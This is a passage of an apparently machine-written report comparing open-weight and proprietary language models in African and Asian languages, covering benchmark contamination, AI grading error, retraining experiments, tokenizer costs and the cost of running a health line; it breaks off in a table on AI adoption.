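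### Leaked questions and AI graders

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is hard to detect because most developers don't publish that data. Most translated tests started as public English tests, some of them years old, while the translations are newer and rarer. A model that has memorized the English questions will do well in English and worse in Zulu, so contamination should make language gaps look too wide.

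Memorization could also exaggerate how much the gap widens outside English. If an open-weight model has memorized more of the English questions than a proprietary model has, the two will seem tied in English and the open-weight model will seem to fall behind only in Zulu, when it was behind in both. Memorization may be part of the reason Qwen3-32B came within 3 points of GPT-5.4 on the English medical questions, though *HealMed* didn't test for it.

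Some evidence suggests that public tests understate how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses 17 tests, puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The difference may arise because public questions leaked into the models' training data, or because the private tests measure harder skills.

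AI graders are a source of error when answers are longer than a letter or a number. When doctors checked GPT-5.5's marks for *HealMed*, using 45 answers per language, its average on the five-point scale was 0.44 points lower than theirs in Chinese and 0.76 lower in Japanese. Both differences are larger than the drop in the models' average marks from English to any of the higher-resource languages, which was at most 0.27. Small gaps between languages in AI-graded answers are therefore very weak evidence of a real difference in quality. The drop from English to Zulu was 1.26 points, which is harder to attribute to grading error, but no doctor checked the Zulu marks.

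The grader may also give higher marks to the stilted wording of machine translation. In 18 of 24 combinations of language and question set, models got lower marks on the versions experts had corrected. But the differences averaged no more than 0.12 points, so they hardly affect the comparison.

GPT-5.5 graded GPT-5.4, and it would distort the comparison more if it favoured its own company's models. Bajpai and colleagues reduced this risk by having three models from different companies vote on each answer. Their graders also had an easier job, because they only had to check each answer against a known correct one.

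### How many months behind?

People who follow AI often measure the gap in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a public proprietary model reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

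How far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones depends on the skill tested. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a lag of 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity in October 2026 and about 7 months on a test of assembling furniture from photos. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag was four months between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts two recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

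None of these estimates is broken down by language. To make such an estimate for Swahili, researchers would need to run every important model on the same Swahili test as each model came out, but the studies here tested a handful of models at a single point in time.

The exam questions allow a rough guess at the extra lag outside English, averaged over 28 languages. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini-2.5-Flash came out within a few months of each other in 2025. The open-weight model led by 7.4 points in English but trailed by 1.1 points in the other languages, so it lost 8.5 points relative to Gemini. Gemini's next Flash model, released about six months later, was 8.7 points more accurate outside English. At that pace, the 8.5 points GPT-OSS-120B lost equal about half a year of progress. This is one pair of models on one test, and another pair could easily give a very different number. But it suggests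 that a three-month lag on a general index can be quite a bit longer for someone who doesn't write in English.

### How much of the gap survives

The gap shrinks a lot in a fairer comparison. Replacing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 almost halved the gap on the exam questions, and correcting the marking removed most of it in Bengali mathematics. Studies that compare a 2026 proprietary model with an early-2025 open-weight model greatly exaggerate how far behind open-weight models are today.

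The evidence that the gap widens in low-resource languages is much stronger. The gap between Gemma-3-27B and o4-mini, which is about the same age, was 4 points wider in Swahili than in English and 11 points wider in Zulu. On AfroBench, the gap between GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3-27B, which came out a month apart, widened by 13 points. Neither age nor bad translation can easily explain these results. But the 40-point figures for Zulu and Bengali are due in large part to how the models wrote their answers or how a program marked them.

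Model size remains the biggest uncertainty, because Gemma is probably much smaller than the models that outscored it. Only the Ghanaian translation test compared a very large, up-to-date open-weight model with proprietary ones in a wide range of African languages. Kimi-K2 was a month newer than Gemini-2.5-Flash and still scored 6 points lower, but the test had no English version, so there is no way to tell whether language contributed to the difference.

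## Experiments on what causes the gap and what narrows it

Gemini and Gemma differ in size, age, training text and much else, so researchers can't tell from their scores why one is better at Zulu. To find causes, they have to change one thing about a model and measure what happens. Outsiders can retrain only models whose weights they have, so most of these experiments use open-weight models.

### Training on more African text

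Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which produces a base model. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In continued pretraining, researchers train an existing base model further on text prediction, mostly in languages it handles poorly.

In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) further trained six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models (five, according to the abstract) for 20 African languages, using about 26 billion tokens. The models had 4 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers had 5.3 billion tokens of Afrikaans but only 92 million of Tswana, so they used about a billion of the Afrikaans tokens and went through the Tswana text four times. They also included some English, French, Portuguese and Arabic text to keep the models from forgetting those languages.

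To see which text helped, they trained the same model on different mixtures. These are the average scores of Gemma-3-12B in African languages:

| Text added | Translation | Mathematics | Knowledge | Does one sentence follow from another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 |
| African text only | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| African text, code, mathematics, matched sentence pairs | 65.9 | 27.8 | 48.5 | 42.5 |
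| African text, code, mathematics, synthetic translations | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

Training on African-language text alone improved translation by 13 points but slightly lowered the scores in mathematics and general knowledge. Yu and colleagues suspect that web text in these languages covers too few subjects, and that the model therefore lost some of its reasoning ability while learning them. The best mixture added about a billion tokens each of computer code and mathematics, plus 324 million tokens that GPT-4.1 had translated from English. It raised the mathematics score by 7 points compared with African-language text alone.

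It isn't clear how much the translations contributed. On the smaller Gemma-3-4B, code and mathematics raised the mathematics score from 10.7% to 14.7%, and the translations added only another 0.1 points. Yu and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the larger model.

Google's chat version of Gemma-3-12B scored 36.5% on the same mathematics questions, higher than any of the retrained versions. Google's post-training therefore improved mathematics in African languages more than 25 billion tokens of extra text did. The retrained models had no post-training, so they might improve with it, and they would need it before anyone could use them as chatbots.

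### Why a better start did not mean a better finish

Yu and colleagues then used the best mixture on all their starting models. The table leaves out Qwen 3 4B, for which they give no English score. The English and African averages may cover slightly different tasks, so comparing scores within a column is safer than comparing them between columns.

| Starting model | English, before | English, after | African languages, before | African languages, after |
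|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 83.4 | 79.9 | 40.3 | 63.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.1 | 78.7 | 33.5 | 59.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.9 | 71.2 | 54.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1 | 60.6 | 35.3 | 49.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.1 | 56.6 | 40.3 | 47.9 |

Gemma 3 12B started 21 points ahead of Qwen 3 8B in the African languages, but the two were level after the extra training. The five models' final ranking in these languages matches their ranking in English before that training. This supports Yu and colleagues' view that general ability matters more than having seen the languages before, though five models are not many. Their claim that Qwen's architecture also helped is harder to accept, because Alibaba and Google trained their models on different, undisclosed text.

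Gemma 3 12B lost 5.7 points in English and gained 4.0 in African languages such as Hausa and Zulu, so its language gap narrowed more because its English got worse than because its African languages improved. This trade-off is avoidable, since Qwen 3 8B gained 26 points in the African languages and lost nothing in English.

The clearest evidence about causes comes from a later test with a newer model, Qwen 3.5 4B. Training on the original 20 languages barely changed its average score in five others, Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, which went from 32.3 to 32.0. When Yu and colleagues added text in 30 more languages, including these five, the average rose to 48.6, and scores in the original 20 stayed the same. A shortage of text in a language is therefore one cause of a model's weakness in it, and training on other languages, such as Swahili and Yoruba, does not make up for that shortage.

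### How much of the distance to proprietary models is left

The best retrained model, built on Qwen 3 14B, has about half the parameters of the ordinary Gemma-3-27B but scored 2.9 points higher. Its lead came from translation, where it was 15 points ahead, and mathematics, where it was 10 points ahead. Gemma was slightly better on four of the other five tasks.

Yu and colleagues compared their models only with open-weight ones in their main results. But in the scores that Azime and colleagues published for the same seven tasks, GPT-4.1 was 14.4 points ahead of Gemma-3-27B in African languages. Combining the two sets of results suggests that Qwen 3 14B was about 35 points behind GPT-4.1 before the extra training and 11 or 12 behind after it, so the training closed about two thirds of the gap. This estimate is rough because the two studies covered different languages and measured translation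 differently. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now.

### Fine-tuning with a few hundred questions

Fine-tuning is a much cheaper kind of training that uses a small set of examples of a particular task. In *Bridging the Gap*, a 2025 AAAI conference paper, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues made over 400 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B to find out what helps in eight African languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Bambara. They varied the language, subject, quality and number of the training questions, which came from translated tests of common sense and college medicine.

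Scores rose by an average of 5.6% when the training and test questions were in the same language, and by 2.9% when they were in different ones. So some of the improvement probably came from practice with the type of question rather than from learning the language. But some of the languages, such as Sesotho and Setswana, are closely related, so training in one could also teach a model something about the other.

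Question quality also mattered. Alhanai and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how useful each question would be for training, and the top-rated third improved scores by 5.4% more than the lowest-rated third. Professional translation of all the medical questions cost about $11,000, so a university could afford this kind of work, but the gains are far smaller than those from continued pretraining.

### Does post-training make the gap worse?

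Developers do most of their post-training in a few big languages, which could make a model worse at the others. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) checked this by comparing base and post-trained versions of the same models from six open-weight families. The test has about 121,000 pairs of sentences in 101 languages, and the sentences in each pair differ in one word, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

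To compare languages fairly, Chen and Jumelet divide the drop in accuracy by how far the base model was above guessing:

share of ability lost = (base − post-trained) / (base − 50)

Applying this formula to the average scores of the largest model in each family gives the last column:

| Web text in the language | Base | Post-trained | Share of ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (7 languages) | 97.9 | 94.5 | 7% |
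| High (38) | 93.9 | 89.9 | 9% |
| Medium (20) | 83.2 | 79.0 | 13% |
| Low or none (36) | 65.3 | 62.5 | 18% |

Post-training lowered scores by 3 or 4 points in every group of languages. The loss was proportionally largest in the languages with the least text, because scores there started lowest. But the base models already scored 33 points lower in those languages than in the biggest ones, so nearly all of the difference arises in pretraining.

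Part of the apparent damage may come from the test. Chen and Jumelet gave the base models plain sentences and the post-trained ones sentences in a chat format. The test also covers only subject-verb agreement, and its lowest group includes dead languages such as Gothic. The loss ranged from 1.4% for Tiny Aya to 30.9% for Gemma 4, yet Gemma 4 is far better than Gemma 3 at exam questions in other languages, so a loss on this test doesn't stop a model from becoming more useful.

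### A small model built for many languages

*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open-weight model that the company Cohere designed for many languages from the start. The model has 3.35 billion parameters and was trained on 70 languages, ten of them African. Its developers gave smaller languages extra weight in the training text and in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

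On primary-school mathematics in African languages, Cohere's Tiny Aya scored 39.2%, compared with 17.6% for Gemma-3-4B and 6.3% for Qwen3-4B. Over all 35 languages in the test, it came last, with 52.8% against 55.4% and 60.9%. In translation, it beat both on average. Cohere gave up some performance in the big languages for much better results in the small ones, a trade-off few developers have chosen.

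This is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments by Yu and colleagues, because Tiny Aya differs from its rivals in its training text, tokenizer and post-training. 39% is also still a poor score. GPT-5 got over 95% on an earlier version of these questions in Swahili, so a clinic that can run only a model of this size would still have a far less accurate one.

### Using English as a bridge

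Models can sometimes do better without further training if they reason in English. Han and colleagues tested models on their Southeast Asian mathematics and science questions with the instructions and reasoning either both in English or both in the language of the question. The models always did at least as well with English. The advantage was larger in science than in mathematics, and larger in low-resource languages.

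Gemini-2.5-Pro did almost equally well in mathematics whether it reasoned in English or in the language of the question, while the open-weight models Gemma-3-12B and SEA-LION-v4 improved noticeably in science when they reasoned in English. This suggests that part of the open-weight models' problem is sustaining a long argument in Khmer or Lao, rather than understanding the question. Han and colleagues had told every model to reason in the language of the question, so the main results of the Southeast Asian test probably exaggerate the gap, which may be smaller for someone who lets Gemma reason in English.

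The same method also improved summaries. When SEA-LION-v4 summarized an English article in English and then translated the summary, its score rose by 4.4 points in the low-resource languages and 1.0 in the others.

English may have this advantage mainly because models are trained on so much reasoning in English. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Tiny Aya on the same material, except that the worked reasoning was all in English for one and in 45 languages for the other. Outside English, the multilingual version scored at most about 3 points lower on five of six tests. It did much worse on the sixth, advanced mathematics, scoring 11.1% against 18.6%. Training can therefore remove most of the penalty for reasoning in the user's language, at least in a small model.

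For now, it makes sense for most open-weight models to reason in English, as long as they can understand the question and write the answer in the user's language. Reasoning in English would not have helped the models that read the Ilocano word for "week" as "body". A user who doesn't know English also can't check the reasoning, which matters if the question is about, for example, a child's fever.

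### One model, regional models or one model per language

Developers who want to cover many languages can train one model for all of them, one for each region, or one for each language. A shared model can apply what it learns from one language to another, but its languages also compete for a limited number of parameters, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

Very small models seem to do best with one language each. Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, trained models of 180 million and 572 million parameters on 12 languages, separately and together. The separate models were generally better at grammar and at predicting single sentences. The main exception was Northern Sámi, the language with the least text, which benefited from joint training. In most of the languages, even the 180-million-parameter models matched or beat the general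 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and Qwen on these tests. However, the small models would be far worse at answering questions, which the tests don't measure.

Speech experiments support the same conclusion. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) reports that a speech recognizer with 600 million parameters had an average error rate 2.8 points lower when trained on one language than when trained on 50 together. Only eight languages did better in the shared model, and the languages with the fewest recordings did not benefit as a group. In *MGhana-ST* (2026), which tested speech translation for four Ghanaian language varieties, joint training made no real difference for Ga and Twi, but lowered the BLEU score from 15.5 to 8.5 for Ewe and from 47.6 to 42.5 for Fante.

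Sharing one model among many languages seems to work much better for larger text models. Mofakhami and colleagues trained versions of Tiny Aya to reason in one, two or ten languages besides English. Accuracy stayed about the same however many languages they included. But on mathematics questions in languages missing from the reasoning examples, the share of answers with reasoning in the user's language rose from 14% with one added language to 35% with two and 60% with ten. Yu and colleagues' expansion from 20 to 50 African languages also did not reduce performance in the original 20.

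The results conflict less than they seem to. The models that did worse when trained on several languages together mostly had well under a billion parameters, while the ones that coped had 3 or 4 billion and had already been trained on many languages. A larger model may have enough capacity for all the languages, though nobody has run the same comparison at both sizes. The tasks also differ. For a model already trained on some Zulu, learning to reason in it is a smaller change than learning to transcribe it.

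Regional models are a compromise, and the evidence for them is modest. Cohere's regional versions of Tiny Aya improved translation by an average of 1.7 chrF points in Africa and up to 5.5 in South Asia. But regional training can make a model less safe and worse at following instructions, so Salamanca and colleagues had to merge each regional model with the global one. The regional models by Yu and colleagues improved far more, but they were built from models that had seen little African text.

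On this evidence, a group with a decent amount of text and a model of several billion parameters should probably use that one model for many languages. One model per language makes more sense for speech recognition on cheap devices, because each user needs to store only the small model for their own language.

### What is known about proprietary models

None of these experiments shows why proprietary models do better in African languages. Extra text in Ewe or Wolof makes a small open-weight model better at them, so it is reasonable to guess that Google and OpenAI used more such text. But they may also have translated a lot of English text, built bigger models or put more work into post-training. Without their training data, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

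Size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Caciolai and colleagues found that larger Qwen models still did much worse on phone tasks in other languages than in English. Google could presumably have trained Gemini and Gemma on the same text. If it did, the gap between them must come from size or other choices, but this is speculation too.

### Do the gains last?

A specialised model is worth less if the next general one does just as well. Yu and colleagues could test this because Alibaba released Qwen 3.5, which supports 201 languages, up from 119 in Qwen 3. All four models in this table have 4 billion parameters, and the scores are averages over the 20 African languages:

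| Model | Overall | Translation | Mathematics | Topic classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 31.5 | 20.2 | 8.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen 3, retrained | 54.9 | 59.8 | 33.1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 46.0 | 32.1 | 20.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, retrained | 57.1 | 63.6 | 30.5 | 79.7 |

Without retraining, the newer Qwen 3.5 achieved about 60% of the improvement that retraining had given Qwen 3. The retrained Qwen 3 still led by 9 points overall and 28 in translation, but it no longer had an advantage in topic classification.

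Something similar happened with Tiny Aya. Within weeks of Tiny Aya's release, Qwen3.5-4B was 10 points ahead of it in mathematics, averaged across 35 languages, though Tiny Aya was still 7 chrF points better at translation across 66 languages. SEA-LION's lead over the models it builds on has also shrunk.

The training text stays useful longer than the models do. The text that Yu and colleagues collected for Qwen 3 raised Qwen 3.5's score by another 11 points, which is a good argument for programmes that collect text in African languages. But someone has to repeat the training for each new model, and Yu and colleagues used up to 64 Nvidia H100 chips to do it.

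## What each kind of model costs to use in a poorer country

Developers pay to train a model once, but running it costs money each time it answers a question. Companies that sell access to models mostly charge by the token, so the bill depends on the price per token and on how many tokens it takes to represent text in the user's language.

### Why one sentence can take seven times as many tokens

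A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. To build one, developers usually start with bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program finds the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a large collection of text, joins them into a new piece, and repeats until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 to 260,000 pieces. Common English words end up as single tokens, but words in a language that rarely appears in the collection stay split into several tokens because few of their pieces are joined.

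The number of tokens also depends on the script. An English letter takes one byte, while a Burmese, Khmer, Lao or Ethiopic character takes three. A tokenizer that had learned no joins for Lao would split a six-character word into 18 tokens. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) points to another cause of high token counts, in the step before joining, when a program cuts the text into rough words. Many Asian scripts mark vowels with signs attached to consonants. If the program doesn't count these signs as letters, it cuts words apart at the vowels, and later joins can't cross the cuts.

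Researchers had compared tokens per word across languages by 2021, and studies of what the differences cost users followed in 2023. Somide (2026) summarizes two of them in *The African Language Tax*. Petrov and colleagues found that the same content could take up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues compared 22 languages and showed that speakers of the worst-affected languages paid more for the same service.

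The difference is smaller now but still large. In Han and colleagues' study of Southeast Asian languages, Lao took almost 7 times as many tokens as English with GPT-5's tokenizer and 2.3 times as many with Gemini-3-Pro's. Burmese and Khmer also took many more tokens than English, and GPT-5's tokenizer again used the most. Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet, stayed close to English.

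### Have newer tokenizers helped?

Somide counted tokens per word in 19 African languages with 11 tokenizers. These are some of the results:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Hausa | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Swahili | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
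| Zulu | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Amharic | 11.9 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| N'Ko (a West African script) | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 10.9 |

Newer tokenizers mostly produce fewer tokens from the same text. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 pieces, and the number of tokens per Amharic word fell by more than two thirds. A large vocabulary isn't always enough, since Gemma 4 has the largest in the table and still breaks N'Ko into tiny fragments. Recent Claude models also produce roughly 30% more tokens from the same text than older ones, according to Trevor Fox's *Claude Fable 5 API Pricing Calculator*.

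Open-weight models do not consistently need more or fewer tokens than proprietary ones. GPT-5 needs the fewest in the table for Hausa, Swahili and Zulu, while Gemma 4 and Llama 4 need far fewer than GPT-5 for Amharic. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models split text into tokens exactly as GPT-5 does. Some open-weight models need many tokens for South Asian scripts. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports that Odia, a language of eastern India, takes 18.2 tokens per word with Mistral's tokenizer, 13.6 with Qwen3's and 7.6 with DeepSeek-R1's, but 4.1 with one designed for Indian languages.

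Somide calculates a language's extra cost by dividing its tokens per word by the English figure, which makes Zulu 2.26 times as expensive as English with GPT-5. This is too high, because a single Zulu word often expresses what takes several words in English. If a Zulu translation needed 700 words where the English had 1,000, it would cost only 1.6 times as much. The same problem probably inflates the figure for Amharic, though not by enough to account for its nine tokens per word.

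Extra tokens also take time to generate and use up the limited space a model has for text. With GPT-5's tokenizer, a model with room for 128,000 tokens can hold about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic. But the extra tokens don't seem to make answers less accurate. Across 15 African languages, Somide found no correlation between tokens per word and GPT-4o's accuracy.

### Four ways to get a model

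The simplest way to use a language model is through a free chatbot, which needs only a phone or computer and an internet connection. The company that runs the chatbot decides which model free users get and how much they can use it. In July 2026, free users could use GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, in some of ChatGPT's tools, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. CloudZero (2026) reports that Google's paid plans start at $7.99 a month. A free chatbot may be enough for a nurse with a question, but a clinic can't use one to answer thousands of patients automatically.

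For that, the clinic needs a paid interface that lets its own software send messages to a model and get replies. The second option is to buy access from the owner of a proprietary model. The third is to buy it from a company that hosts open-weight models, which works in almost the same way. Both need an internet connection but no special hardware.

The table gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens. Prices for the proprietary models come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, an OpenAI rate card for business customers, Google's price list, and Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2*. The DeepSeek V4 Flash price is Doubleword's own published price, and Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026) lists what the hosting company Together AI charged for the other open-weight models in July.

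| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (proprietary) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) | 0.30 | 2.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (proprietary) | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (proprietary) | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (proprietary) | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, hosted | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B, hosted | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Kimi K2.6, hosted | 1.20 | 4.50 |
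| DeepSeek V4 Pro, hosted | 1.74 | 3.48 |

Open-weight models are not always cheaper. Output from Kimi K2.6 costs about a ninth as much as output from the best proprietary models, but nine times as much as output from GPT-6 Luna. Competition from open-weight models may partly explain Luna's low price. In July, OpenAI cut the price of the previous Luna by roughly 80%, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. If that pressure contributed to the cut, open-weight models also save money for people who use only proprietary ones.

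Low prices don't help someone who can't pay or whose country the company doesn't serve. OpenAI and Anthropic sell only to countries on their published lists, which leave out Iran and North Korea, for example. Anthropic takes payment only in US dollars, normally by credit card. Hosts of open-weight models can be just as strict. DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* says customers must pay in advance and lose access when the money runs out. Dollar prices also expose customers to exchange-rate changes. The dollar rose from about 900 naira to 1,360 between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Somide, so a bill for the same number of dollars cost a Nigerian company 51% more in naira.

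The fourth option is to run an open-weight model on one's own hardware, which requires no permission and, after the download, no internet connection. A laptop can run only a small model. Gemma 4 31B needs about 62 gigabytes for its weights at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one Nvidia H100, a server chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. According to PromptCost's *DeepSeek V4 Released April 2026* (2026), the weights of DeepSeek V4 Flash take up 160 gigabytes and those of V4 Pro take up 865. V4 Pro would need at least 11 H100s.

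### A health line with 100,000 messages a month

Suppose a health line answers 100,000 text messages a month, with 50 words in each question and 150 in each reply. The cost of each part is

messages × words per message × tokens per word × price per token

With GPT-6 Luna in Amharic, and assuming that Luna splits text as GPT-5 does, the questions cost 100,000 × 50 × 8.97 × $0.0000001, or about $4.50. The replies cost 100,000 × 150 × 8.97 × $0.0000005, or about $67.30. The total is $72 a month. This table does the same sum for other models and languages, assuming that DeepSeek V4 Flash uses the same tokenizer as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-6.2 Astra the same one as GPT-5:

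| Model | English | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, hosted | $4 | $8 | $29 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $10 | $15 | $72 |
| Gemma 4 31B, hosted | $20 | $34 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $780 | $1,198 | $5,740 |

Gemma costs more than twice as much as Luna in Swahili but less than Luna in Amharic, because it uses only a third as many tokens as Luna in that language. So a health line can't tell which model is cheapest from a price list alone.

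The choice of model affects cost far more than the language does. Astra costs 80 times as much as Luna in any language, while Amharic costs about seven times as much as English with either model. CEPA, a think tank, warned in an August 2026 article that this "token tax" drives up the cost of AI for speakers of some languages. It does, but the amount depends on the model. With Luna, the tax comes to $62 a month for the entire health line, which few health services would notice, while with Astra it is almost $5,000 a month, which could well determine whether the service exists.

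The cost in Somide's own health example is much higher, at $376,678 a year for 200,000 Amharic queries a month. But the example assumes 1,000-word queries, which hardly anyone sends to a health line, and 1,500-word replies, at GPT-5 prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

The simple sum leaves out reasoning and instructions. Models often reason before they answer, and Google charges for the reasoning as output. If Luna wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning per message, the reasoning would add $50 a month. If Luna reasoned in English whatever the user's language, Amharic would cost only about twice as much as English in total ($122 against $60). A real service would also send the model instructions with each message. Instructions of 2,000 tokens would add $20 a month, or about $2 at OpenAI's lower rate for repeated text.

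### When does renting a server pay?

Instead of paying per token, the health line could rent a chip and run Gemma 4 on it. The rent is the same however many messages arrive, so the break-even point is

monthly rent ÷ saving per message

Wyse (2026) records that Together AI charged $3.99 an hour for one H100 in April. That is about $2,913 for a month of 730 hours. The saving per message is whatever the health line would otherwise have paid for tokens:

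| Instead of | Break-even, Amharic | Break-even, Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, hosted | 5.8 million messages a month | 8.5 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 million | 19 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 51,000 | 243,000 |

At 100,000 Amharic messages a month, renting a chip costs about 58 times as much as buying the same model from a host. The host can share its chips among many customers, while the health line pays for a chip that sits idle most of the time. Renting the chip for only eight hours a day would cut the rent and the break-even volume by two thirds, but breaking even would still take 1.9 million messages a month.

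The last row makes renting a chip look more attractive for an Amharic service than it is. If a health line's operators are willing to replace Astra with Gemma, they can get Gemma from a host for $50 a month, so they have no financial reason to rent a chip for $2,913.

Even the figures in the first row are probably too low. To answer 5.8 million Amharic messages a month, the chip would have to generate about 1,000 tokens a second, day and night. Most people write during the day, so the service would probably need a second chip for busy hours and someone to look after the server. The weights are free to download, but for a small service, downloading and running them is the more expensive way to use an open-weight model.

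### Phone calls cost much more than texts

Many people who need a health line can't read and would have to call, which costs more than text. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for its live voice model, so 100,000 three-minute calls a month would cost $15,000, about 200 times as much as the Amharic text service with Luna. Google's live model is cheaper, at about 0.5 cents a minute for listening and 1.8 cents for speaking. One advantage of per-minute pricing for speakers of Amharic or Lao is that a minute costs the same in every language.

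Renting a chip makes more sense for speech. OpenAI charges 1.7 cents a minute for live transcription alone, or $5,100 a month for the health line's 100,000 three-minute calls. The largest Omnilingual ASR model, an open-weight transcriber that did about as well as Gemini on spontaneous African speech, fits on one H100, which rents for $2,913 a month. Renting becomes cheaper above about 171,000 minutes a month, or 57,000 calls. To handle all 100,000 calls, the chip would have to transcribe about seven at once on average and more at busy times, which is probably feasible. The health line would still need a text model to write the answers and another model to read them aloud.

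### Where the chips are

Sadki (2026) argues in *You cannot download a data centre* that health ministries in most developing countries can have their own models but not their own hardware. The calculations above support this for the biggest models. Low-income countries have hardly any of the world's data-centre capacity, though that group excludes India, Kenya and Nigeria, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income.

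The supply of AI chips is growing, but very unevenly. In 2025, the African company Cassava Technologies announced plans for 12,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over several years. India's government said the same year that it had made about 38,000 AI chips available to researchers and companies at a subsidised price of around 65 rupees (about 75 US cents) an hour. At that price, the rent in the example and the break-even volume would both fall by about four fifths. A health ministry in a country without such a scheme can rent chips abroad, but it would again depend on a foreign company and a working internet connection.

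### What open weights offer besides price

A clinic with an unreliable internet connection may have to choose between a model on its own laptop and no model at all, in which case prices per token are irrelevant. It needs a model small enough to run on the laptop and good enough in its patients' language, but small general-purpose models usually aren't good enough in Amharic or Zulu.

Running a model locally also keeps patients' messages private. Google lets developers use some Gemini models for free, but it improves its products with content from free users, which it doesn't do with content from paying customers. This makes the free version a bad choice for a health line. A hosted open-weight model isn't automatically more private than a proprietary one, because the messages still go to another company's servers.

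Open-weight models have a clearer advantage in adaptation. Continued pretraining made them far better at African languages, and nobody outside Google or OpenAI can do that to Gemini or GPT-6. OpenAI has also closed its lighter fine-tuning service to new users, and existing customers can use their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models. Together AI fine-tunes smaller open-weight models from 48 cents per million tokens, according to Wyse.

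Open weights also protect users if a company withdraws a model or raises its price. Google plans to double the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash on 1 January 2027, and according to Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), the price of its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, was due to double on 1 December. Hosts of open-weight models also raise prices and withdraw models. DeepSeek once charged $0.0028 per million tokens for repeated input to V4 Flash, according to an earlier DeepSeek price list, but its *Models & Pricing* now gives $0.007, or $0.014 at peak times. Future AGI's *Together AI models & pricing* marks Gemma 4 31B, the model in the worked example, as deprecated at Together AI, which usually means that a host plans to drop it. But a health line built on Gemma could move to another host or, at worst, rent a chip and run the same model itself. If Google retired a Gemini model, a health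 line built on it would have to switch to a different model and test all its Amharic answers again.

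## Who uses AI in poorer countries, and what field trials found

The most detailed figures on AI use come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). They cover people aged 15 to 64 and compare the Global North, roughly the rich countries, with the Global South, a loose term for developing countries that includes middle-income ones such as India and Brazil. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next update.

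| Share using generative AI | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
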